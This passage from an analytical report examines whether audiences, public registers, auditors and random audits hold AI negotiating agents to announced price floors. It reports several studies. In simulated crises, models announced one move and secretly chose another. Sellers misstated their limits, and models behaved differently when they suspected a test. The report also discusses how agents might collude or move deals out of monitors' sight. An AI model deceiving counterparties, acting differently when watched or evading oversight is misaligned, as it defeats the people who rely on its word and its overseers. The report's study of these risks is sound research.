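The reason publicity had any effect is unclear. Defecting gains an agent 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, but it leaves the agent's public score 2 points lower than cooperating would. Cooperating is therefore better only if each point of reputation is worth more than 1 in the first case, or more than 0.5 in the second. The prompt put no value on reputation, and there was no second round in which to use it. The models may have responded as if there would be later rounds, or as if the scoring rule were a hint that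 they should cooperate. The public version also added both an audience and a score, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being seen from the effect of having a score at stake. No agent had announced what it would do, so none could break a commitment.

A longer game in the same study suggests that some agents overlook future consequences unless reminded of them. Over 30 rounds with one opponent, Qwen3-8B often considered only the payoff of a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 4*p* + 1 and cooperating earns 3*p*. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so the model defected. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. With it, the gap between the model's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder had no effect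 on Llama. A seller's agent that reasons like Qwen might accept 70 even when later losses make that a mistake, unless its instructions mention those losses.

### A record among strangers

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared a public record with other ways of sustaining cooperation. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points. In repeated play, an agent kept the same partner. In the reputation versions, it met a new partner each round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. The fuller reputation version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

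The table shows average payoffs, not rates of cooperation, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, no record | 0.07 |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can play for the agents | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments between the agents | 0.80 |

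The margins are wide, about ±0.14 for both the simple record and repeated play. The models' ranking also changed with the arrangement. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning did best of the six in repeated play (0.65) and worst with the simple record (0.20).

In theory, a record can sustain full cooperation in these games. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A cooperative choice stays visible for three more rounds, which the game reaches with probabilities of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. The agent therefore recovers its loss, on average, if the choice makes each of the next three partners at least 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate, since 2 × 0.26 × 1.95 is about 1.

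The agents punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This weakens the incentive to cooperate, which depends on how much better agents treat partners with good records than partners with bad ones.

Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly, since they did better with shorter histories and less information about earlier partners. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions. None mentioned reciprocity, which the models sometimes gave as a reason in repeated play. These findings don't explain why, in games with a record, cooperation rose when the chance of another round fell, although a shorter future should make reputation less valuable. Tewolde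 and colleagues leave the question open, and note that an earlier experiment with people found the opposite, with more giving when help was returned indirectly than when partners repaid each other.

This gives the seller reason to doubt that a record strangers can look up will hold the agent to its floor as well as assumed in the earlier arithmetic. A single regular buyer might be more effective.

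### Gossip

Agents responded much more strongly to an audience in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its main game, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to help another, who gained more than the donor lost. No pair met twice, so no agent could return a favour directly. In one version, only the two agents involved knew what had happened. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones.

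Without the messages, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and the other six models never helped. With the messages, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. The audience here could affect the agents' later earnings, so this is better evidence than SODE that the prospect of others finding out can change what an agent does.

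The reasoning models also responded to the prospect of future rounds roughly as theory predicts. Helping can be worthwhile if the weight of the next round, relative to the present one, is at least *cost*/*benefit*, and these models helped more as later rounds counted for more. When they knew in advance which round would be the last, they mostly refused to help, with or without gossip.

The content of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about which number was good. Even with a convention, several models did worse than they had with words. This might partly explain the poor results for reputation in CoopEval, where agents saw bare lists of past moves, but the two studies also used different games, mostly different models and different weights on the future.

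When two colluding agents always defected and spread false gossip, praising each other and smearing everyone else, most models still earned more than the colluders because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

Zhu and colleagues built their agents to gossip. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) looked at what agents do unprompted, and found less gossip about absent third parties on Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, than on PTT, a forum for people. So other agents may not hear that a seller took 70 after announcing 80 unless someone sets up a way for the news to spread.

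### What an audience of AI agents would punish

An audience helps a negotiator commit only if it punishes the right thing. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. They told the model whether the other person had a good or bad reputation and asked it to call the potential helper good or bad.

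Nearly all the models agreed that helping a person of good repute is good and refusing is bad, but they disagreed about helping or refusing people of bad repute. Researchers who study reputation distinguish four standards for such judgments, and Pires and colleagues simulated how much cooperation each would sustain if everyone shared the same opinions.

| Standard | Helping someone of bad repute | Refusing someone of bad repute | Cooperation in the simulation |
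|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer ones generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its standard worked best when everyone shared one opinion of each person. When each observer kept a private opinion, its standard was almost the worst, and cooperation was near zero.

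Nobody in these descriptions had announced anything, so the study doesn't measure punishment for breaking one's word. But it suggests that a seller could be judged badly for keeping its word. A seller that announced a price of 80 has to refuse 70, even though both sides would gain from the deal. A judge who cares only about whether an agent helped would disapprove of a seller that refused and approve of one that gave in. Under simple standing, the refusal would be acceptable only if the buyer had a bad reputation. Audiences like these would make a promise to deliver the phone more credible, but they would make a threat to walk away less credible.

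Instructions can change these standards, though not always helpfully. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models shifted toward image scoring, the standard least favourable to a seller that refuses. All 21 models are now old, and their verdicts also varied with the names and setting in the description.

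### Whose record suffers

The previous section assumed that buyers would hold one copy's retreat against every copy selling under the same name. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, offers some evidence on whether AI buyers would do this. Agents running on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models were placed in two arbitrarily named groups and divided points among one another for ten rounds. On most models, agents that had watched a group's members favour each other came to favour their own group, including strangers with the same label.

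A single offence did not spread to the rest of the group in this way. After one member cheated, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheater nothing, and on 14 of the 15 their treatment of the other members changed by less than 1 point out of 10. Chen concludes that one act is enough to change an individual's reputation, but that agents infer a group's norms from repeated behaviour. Similarly, buyers' agents might blame a single retreat on the copy that made it, and trust the shared name less only after several retreats. However, copies run by one principal have more in common than members of an arbitrary group, so a buyer that knew this might generalise sooner.

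Agents' willingness to give up a point to punish the cheater depended heavily on the model. For 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. All the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the same, but only 12% of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents and none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents did.

In another test, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. When the agents ran on the stronger models, the victim still gave the two almost nothing fifteen rounds later, even if they had apologised or returned the points. An excuse might therefore help a seller less with AI buyers than it helped the presidents in Levy and colleagues' survey, although mistreating someone is a different offence from abandoning a price.

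### What agents announce and what they do

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced a move and separately chose its real one. The two moves matched about 70% of the time on average. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, and 50% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The 70% match rate between what the models said and what they did doesn't necessarily mean that they bluffed habitually. Payne's breakdown for Claude shows that in many of the mismatches, Claude went further than it had said it would.

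| Level of escalation | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Once a crisis became serious, Claude hardly ever did less than it had threatened, so there was almost no backing down for an audience cost to deter. The models chose the announcement and the action together, before the other side could respond, so a mismatch was a deception from the start rather than a concession under pressure. Because opponents saw both the announcements and the actions, we can't infer from the match rate what an agent would do unobserved.

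Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and they did so when the side making the threat had already shown that it would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that the models may treat every concession as ruinous for their reputation, or that their training makes it hard for them to give in. In one game Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". A real audience may not make an agent any firmer if it already behaves as though it is being watched.

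Models were much more willing to settle in the bargaining experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). Two copies of a model haggled over cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. Both sent a price and a message in each round. Their private limits always left room for a deal, and they had no memory of earlier negotiations and no audience.

In some trials, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully the informed agent described its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for openness even at its own expense. The five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a floor about $1 above its real one. Yet at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a sale regardless of the model or what the agents knew, so the limits that agents claimed rarely stopped them from trading, as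 one would expect of cheap talk.

The other result is harder to reconcile with theory. The agent that knew less got the better price with all five models. An uninformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer, for instance, took about 70% of the gain from trade. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, and the informed agents conceded too much in response. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to a commitment to a tough position. AI opponents therefore sometimes give way to a demand that has no penalty behind it, so if a seller announces 80 and gets a good price, the number alone may be the reason.

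Researchers need to observe agents' choices because what agents say they would do can differ from what they do. In one of Chen's tests, another group persecuted the agent's group, and a neutral third group was available. No agent running GPT-4.1 said it would leave its group, but every one gave up 3 of its 10 points to leave. Choices can also mislead when the agent gives up nothing by making them. When agents divided points they could not keep, a group label alone produced a median bias of about 6 points among the models that responded to it. This bias fell to about 2 points when the agents could keep the points.

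### Suspicion of being tested

Recent models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. A model told that its choice is anonymous may suspect, correctly, that researchers are still recording it. If it behaves as though it is watched in both conditions, the difference between public and private choices shrinks, and the experiment understates the effect of an audience. The experiment can also overstate the effect, because a model that recognises a familiar game may guess that the researchers expect more cooperation in the public version and cooperate more in that version.

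### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether an agent holds to a stated demand more firmly when others are watching. SODE varies observation, but its agents make no announcements. Payne's crises include announcements but have no unobserved version, and the bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* have no audience.

The seller with the floor of 80 would make a suitable test. The item is worth 60 to the seller's principal and 100 to the buyer. The researchers instruct every seller to announce the floor of 80, since sellers that chose whether to announce might differ in other ways. The buyer always hears the announcement. The researchers vary whether other agents also hear it and see the final price, and whether a sale below 80 costs the seller 20. Both sides know which version they are in. If each agent only maximises its earnings and the buyer offers 70, theory predicts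 the following.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the buyer hears the floor** | Seller accepts 70 | Seller refuses 70, so the buyer has to pay 80 |
| **Other agents also hear it and see the price** | Seller accepts 70 | Seller refuses 70, so the buyer has to pay 80 |

The two rows are the same because, on this theory, an audience matters only through the penalty it imposes. If sellers turned down 70 more often in the bottom left cell than in the top left, being watched would matter apart from any penalty. This comparison works only if the observers in the bottom left cell cannot affect the seller's later earnings, since losing those earnings would also be a penalty. In the top right cell, the marketplace could deduct the 20 automatically.

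Researchers should measure each side's concessions separately. In a live negotiation, if the seller announces a minimum of 80 and the buyer believes it, the buyer will offer 80 immediately, and nobody learns whether the seller would have accepted 70. The same selection effect hides audience costs in historical crises. Researchers could test how firm the seller's agent is by pairing it with a scripted buyer that always offers 70, and how far the buyer's agent gives way by pairing it with a scripted seller that always announces a minimum of 80.

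The results would be easier to interpret if some sellers announced nothing and if the penalty varied. Sellers that announce nothing would supply the comparison Fearon asked for and show how much of any gain comes from naming a high number. With penalties of 5, 12 and 20, the lowest price worth accepting for a seller is 65, 72 and 80 respectively, and a buyer that understands the incentive should offer just enough to match. A buyer that offered 80 in all three cases would be reacting to the announcement, or to the mention of a penalty, rather than to the penalty's size.

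The experiment would need about 290 negotiations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as SODE's 11.6 points, and about 2,600 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 3.9 points. These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and that about half of sellers refuse 70 when nobody is watching.

Researchers would also have to account for models that suspect they are being tested. One way is to run the same comparison in a working market like Anthropic's Project Deal, where the penalty could come out of the principal's money. They could also check whether the result holds in negotiations where the model's reasoning never mentions a test, although a model may suspect one without writing it down.

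## What rules for monitoring AI negotiations would have to provide

An audience can hold the seller to its minimum price of 80 only if it sees both the announcement and the sale and punishes the seller for selling below it, and if the buyer knows this beforehand. Voters hear about a president's threats from the news, but agents that bargain in private messages have no audience unless monitoring rules provide one. Those rules would have to specify what to record, who sees the record and what happens after a breach.

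The rules have to require a record of each commitment and its outcome. The record of the commitment needs exact terms and an expiry date, because a seller that said it would refuse 70 and then accepts it a month later may not have broken its word. The record of the outcome has to include side payments and accessories. It also has to include negotiations that ended without a sale, because otherwise a seller that refused 70 and lost the buyer will look the same as one that never had a buyer.

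The record must belong to an identity that the seller cannot cheaply replace, since a seller that can restart under a new name for about 6 will do so to avoid a cost of 18. Whoever reads the record must also have a reason to act on it. Later buyers have one because they gain by bargaining harder with a seller that has accepted 70 before. A marketplace or regulator has one only if its rules or income provide it.

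### How often a breach must come to light

The cost of 18 in lost business assumes that the sale at 70 always reaches the record. If it does so with probability *r*, the expected cost is 18*r*. Accepting 70 earns the seller 10, so the floor binds against that offer only if 18*r* exceeds 10, which requires *r* to be above about 56%. If *r* is 75%, the expected cost is 13.50, and a buyer can get the item for slightly more than 73.50. If *r* is 25%, slightly more than 64.50 is enough.

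A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of discovery. A seller who would lose 36 if caught would refuse an offer of 70 even if the chance of discovery were only 28%. A marketplace can adjust the size of a deposit that the seller would forfeit, but nobody sets how much later business the seller would lose.

False alarms also weaken the commitment. If the record wrongly shows a retreat 10% of the time when the seller has kept to its floor, standing firm has an expected cost of 1.80. About 66% of real breaches then have to come to light to deter the seller from accepting 70.

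These figures hold only if discovery is random, but the seller and buyer can avoid discovery by moving the deal to an unrecorded channel, just as a secret refund can defeat an escrow contract. A regime that captures 90% of all sales may therefore capture far fewer than 90% of broken floors.

### When the buyer cannot be sure of the commitment

The seller can also lose the benefit of commitment if the buyer has imperfect information about whether the seller is committed. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

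Suppose the seller can place a deposit of 20 that it forfeits if it sells below 80, and that arranging the deposit costs 1. The buyer gets an automatic notice of whether the seller has placed the deposit, and this notice is wrong 1% of the time. The buyer then offers either 80 or 70.

| | Buyer offers 80 | Buyer offers 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller places the deposit** | Seller 19, buyer 20 | Seller −1, buyer 0 (no sale) |
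| **Seller places no deposit** | Seller 20, buyer 20 | Seller 10, buyer 30 |

If the notice were always right, the seller would place the deposit and get 19 instead of 10. If the notice can be wrong, a buyer that is certain the seller has placed the deposit will dismiss any notice to the contrary as an error and offer 80 anyway. But a seller that expects 80 whatever the notice shows can save 1 by not placing the deposit, so the buyer's certainty would be mistaken. If each side must choose one definite plan, the only equilibrium is for the seller to place no deposit and for the buyer to offer 70 and ignore the notice. This holds even if the notice is wrong only once in a million times.

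Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If these are allowed and the noise is small, there is always another equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, the seller places the deposit 98% of the time, skipping it just often enough that the buyer has to take the notice into account. When the notice shows no deposit, there is still a one-in-three chance that the seller placed one. This makes offers of 80 and 70 equally good for the buyer, who then offers 80 about 90% of the time. The seller earns 18.98 on average, almost the full 19.

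Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of leaders who chose the committing move rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction was that leaders would give up on committing, and experienced players did the opposite. (With a perfect signal the number slipped from 15 to 14, apparently because some students got bored.)

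Small errors in a register are therefore unlikely to make commitments worthless, at least among people. The effort of consulting the register may be a bigger problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader's action removes the value of committing. A buyer who is sure that the deposit exists won't pay even a penny to check, and a seller that knows nobody will check has no reason to place it. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second mover chooses how much to pay for a more precise signal. A marketplace could avoid the problem by automatically sending the register entry to the buyer's agent with the asking price.

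### Four regimes for the same sale

The regimes below differ in who learns that the seller announced 80 and took 70.

| | Who sees what | Who punishes the sale at 70 | Effect on threats and promises | Effect on collusion between sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public transcripts** | Everyone sees every message and price | Later buyers | Strengthens both | Helps it most |
| **Public register** | Everyone sees the commitment and the outcome | Later buyers | Strengthens both | Helps it if the register shows prices |
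| **Platform score** | The platform sees everything; buyers see a number | The platform, and buyers who avoid low scores | Mainly strengthens promises to deliver | Gives rivals little help |
| **Confidential auditor** | The auditor sees everything; the public sees the rules and penalties | The auditor, by taking a deposit | Depends on the auditor's rules | Can expose it, if the auditor compares sellers |

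Public transcripts give the audience the most information. A later buyer can see that the seller dropped to 70 because of a scratch, and can judge whether the scratch was a real reason. But that buyer can see if the seller's agent revealed that the item is worth only 60 to its principal. Transcripts also show other sellers that a buyer who paid 80 concedes under pressure. Each offer becomes a public demand, which raises the risk of deadlock when both sides have an audience.

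A register of commitments and outcomes avoids most of this exposure. It might show only "floor of 80, sold at 70", or just "floor of 80, broken". Later buyers can still learn from the shorter entry that the seller's floors are not firm, but neither they nor rival sellers can see how far the seller dropped. Neither entry records the reason, so a seller who lowered the price after finding a scratch looks the same as one who was bluffing.

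A score can hide the retreat. If the seller has 199 clean transactions, one broken floor lowers its score from 100% to 99.5%. If buyers respond by paying 0.05 less on each later deal, the total cost at a *d* of 0.9 is only 0.45, far less than the 10 that the seller gains by accepting. The platform also has little reason to make the penalty heavier. With a commission of 5%, it earns 3.50 on a sale at 70 and nothing if the seller refuses and the buyer leaves. It does have reason to punish sellers who fail to deliver, because they drive buyers away. A score therefore works much better for the promise to send the phone than for the threat to withhold it.

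An auditor can penalize a seller with a fixed forfeit instead of lost business. If the auditor checks a fraction *q* of sales and takes the seller's deposit *F* when it finds a sale below the floor, the seller refuses an offer of 70 when *qF* is greater than 10. With a deposit of 20, the auditor has to check more than half of all sales. With a deposit of 100, it has to check a little over one in ten, or one in five to secure the full price of 80. The buyer needs to know only the size of the deposit and the rate of checking, not the details of anyone else's transactions. The auditor can also investigate a seller's excuse without publishing it.

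It is hard to know whether the auditor does its job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. The paper cites a 2009 finding by Edelman that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. It suggests overseeing certifiers and requiring them to be open about their methods. Confidentiality makes an auditor harder to check, because outsiders can't see the breaches it misses.

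### How public records can help sellers collude

Publishing prices lets buyers hold a seller to its word, but it also helps sellers enforce a cartel. Suppose two sellers offer identical phones, each worth 60 to its seller, and both charge 80. Each makes one sale a round and gains 20. If one cut its price to 79 and made both sales, it would gain 38 in that round. When the other found out, it would cut its price to 60 for good, and neither would gain anything from then on.

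With a *d* of 0.9, undercutting is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for at least eight rounds. A register that publishes each price immediately therefore protects the cartel, and one that waits eight rounds makes cheating on the cartel profitable. (The other seller would notice the missing sales sooner, but might not know whether to blame its rival or a shortage of buyers.)

The delay also postpones the cost of breaking a public floor. If one in five later buyers checks the record, a delay of eight rounds cuts that cost from 18 to about 8.60, too little to make the seller refuse 70. If half of them check, the cost after the delay is still about 21.50, enough to secure the full price of 80. So a delay can break up a cartel without ruining commitments, but only where many buyers check the record.

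Public price floors can also create a cartel. Two sellers that each announce a minimum of 80 have told each other what price to hold without exchanging a private message. If buyers then bargain harder with whichever seller breaks its floor, they help enforce a cartel that raises the prices they pay.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that collusion takes a group, so a monitor has to combine information about several agents to detect it. They suggest correlated price movements as one warning sign. A confidential auditor with access to every seller's records could look for such patterns, though sellers with the same costs also tend to change their prices together without colluding. Full transcripts might not reveal collusion to ordinary readers. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency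 (ARIA), lists concealing the true nature of an interaction from overseers among the things that agents may be able to do and people cannot.

### Checking agents' claims at random

Checking every negotiation would take a lot of resources. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested a less demanding mechanism in which one agent submits claims in a fixed format and another checks a random sample of them.

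In their experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent acted as a trader and proposed trades, and another acted as a risk manager and accepted or rejected them. The trader could attach a short explanation and four typed claims, which covered its intent, whether two measures of risk were within their limits, and its confidence. The risk manager audited each proposal with probability *q*, checking up to four of the claims against the facts. Each version ran for 200 episodes with each of five random seeds. About half of the proposals were borderline, meaning they complied with the limits but came within 8% of them.

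Without the claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of borderline proposals when there were no audits, and none when it audited every proposal. With the claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff on borderline proposals averaged 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Part of this gain follows from the design, since the risk manager's rules required it to reject unclear proposals without checkable claims. Bańka and Chudziak also didn't test a version with free text alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the fixed format and how much from the extra information.

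The evidence that audits deter lying is weaker. Suppose the trader gains *V* if the manager accepts a proposal that breaks the limits, and loses *L* if caught in an audit. Ignoring the cost of writing the claims, lying is unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is at least *V*/(*V* + *L*). Bańka and Chudziak varied *V* and *L* but audited 30% of proposals throughout, so the chance of being caught was at most 30%.

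| Gain from a bad approval | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter lying | Share of approved proposals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

In the second row, a trader that always lied would have expected to gain at least 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 each time, yet bad approvals hardly rose. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% in the main experiment when there were no audits. Something other than the risk of being caught must have kept them low. The trader may have reported most violations honestly, which would have let the manager reject those proposals without an audit.

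Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that checking a single random claim deters lying about as well as checking all four. The rate of bad approvals was 0.6% with one check and 1.0% with four. But none of the single-claim audits failed, compared with 26% of the full ones, so the single checks may not have deterred lying.

The format could still be useful for a register of commitments. A seller could record its floor, its expiry date, the final price and any side payments, and an auditor could compare a random sample with payment records. By the same formula, if the auditor checks 30% of sales and always finds any hidden retreat in them, deterring a seller that would gain 10 by hiding one requires a penalty of more than 23 as well as the loss of the 10. Checking finished sales at random also makes it harder for an agent to behave well only when it suspects a test. However, the experiment assumed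 that every audit could establish the truth, which would be difficult when the buyer and seller both want to hide a payment.

### Identifiers, logs and registries

Several groups have proposed ways to keep such records. Chan, Ezell and colleagues describe identifiers that show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring that flags problems, and activity logs for later investigation. They add that logs may have to outlast the agent, and that investigators may need to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work. A register of commitments would likewise have to keep an agent's record after it is replaced and link that record to its successor's. Otherwise a principal could break its commitment to a floor and escape the consequences by replacing its agent.

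They also suggest limiting what each reader can see. One reader might get only summary statistics, another records without names, and a third might have to justify a request for a particular record. But logs kept by the companies that run agents would not cover agents that people run on their own hardware, and a seller could use one of those to avoid a record.

An identifier's usefulness depends on what it refers to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance, such as a single chat session. This would help trace one bad sale, but the record would end with the session unless the ID also led to the principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which connects an agent or its actions to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and confirm to buyers that the seller has no other accounts, without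 naming the seller.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A seller with only a local identifier can leave a bad record behind by moving to another marketplace.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning reputation into a collection of signed digital certificates. A marketplace could issue one for a completed sale, and the seller's agent would store it and show it to later buyers, who could check the signature. This works well for promises of delivery but badly for broken commitments, because a seller has no reason to show a certificate recording that it backed down. Buyers would need a complete list of the seller's certificates from the issuer, or at least a count of the commitments the seller had made.

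Tomašev and colleagues also recommend cryptographic proofs that let an agent show, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its budget. Some of these proofs would protect privacy by preventing observers from linking an agent's activities over time, but they would also prevent later buyers from learning that a seller broke its price floor last week. A compromise would be to let agents hide their budgets and other customers while keeping their commitments linked to one identity.

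One proposal for enforcement is to use automated monitors, a second layer of automated judges that could freeze transactions, and human experts for the hardest cases. All of this would depend on tamper-proof records. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that break the rules, or even make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.

The systems already in use are older and more limited. Chan, Wei and colleagues point to bank identity checks and website logins, which tie an agent's actions to a user's account, though sometimes only to a pseudonym. They found no comparable system for interactions between agents. Software for building agents already logs some actions, but the logs usually belong to whoever runs the agent. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) discusses a proposed registry that would give a company's administrators access to each agent's identity,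 owner and task history. This would help the company supervise its own agents, but an outside buyer would still need access to learn whether an agent had broken its price floor.

The broader proposals are not yet in general use. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* still described the work by Chan and colleagues as academic proposals. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent, and that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

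ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on tools that would let agents negotiate and verify commitments directly, without a shared platform that sees everything. The plan includes a way for agents to prove to their users what happened in a negotiation. In the programme's Arena, a physical site in Britain, agents will run small organisations that trade and sell real products while rival teams try to find weaknesses. ARIA expects to open the site in early 2027, later than its original target of the third quarter of 2026. The Arena could be a realistic place to test whether sellers keep to the price floors they announce, if its designers record announcements as well as sales.

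### Should every public commitment be costly to break?

One option is to penalise every broken public commitment. Buyers would not have to work out which announcements were serious, and nobody would have to decide whether a floor of 80 is a promise to the principal or a threat to the buyer. If the rule had exceptions, sellers would have a reason to word their announcements to qualify for them. For example, if the penalty applied only to firm floors, many sellers would say they were "looking for around 80" instead of committing to a minimum of 80.

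But a general rule would also enforce commitments that nobody should want enforced, such as an extortionist's threats and a cartel's matching price floors. It would enforce mistaken commitments too. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that an agent that misunderstands its user could commit money to a project the user does not support, and they leave open when commitments between agents should be legally enforceable. The rule would also discourage useful talk, because a seller that could be penalised for mentioning the price it hoped to get might not mention one.

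The size of the penalty is another problem for a general rule. A forfeit of 20 is enough to hold the seller to its floor when it sells a phone, but it would have no effect in the sale of a company. A penalty that is too small can also be worse than no penalty.

The alternative is to enforce only commitments that an agent has marked as binding, with a stated deposit and expiry date. The deposit could be sized to fit the deal, and a principal could require its agent to ask permission before marking a commitment as binding. This is also closer to how people already use contracts.

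Even so, negotiators would be under some pressure to mark their limits as binding. Once sellers can mark a floor this way, a seller that announces 80 without marking it reveals that it may accept less. The same pressure makes unresolved defenders bluff in the deterrence model by Sawada and colleagues. If most sellers mark their floors and most buyers mark their caps, this could cause the same deadlocks as a general rule.

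For that reason, a voluntary system would still need limits on what agents can make binding. Promises to deliver, pay or keep information private are the easiest to justify, since the other side wants them kept. The register should not support threats to cause harm. Price floors are harder to judge because they can give a seller useful bargaining power but can also cause deadlock and support a cartel. A marketplace could allow them if the seller posts a deposit, and show each floor only to the buyer in that negotiation and a confidential auditor. The buyer would then know that a floor of 80 was firm, and rival sellers would not learn the number. However, only the deposit would discourage the seller from backing down, because later buyers would never find out.
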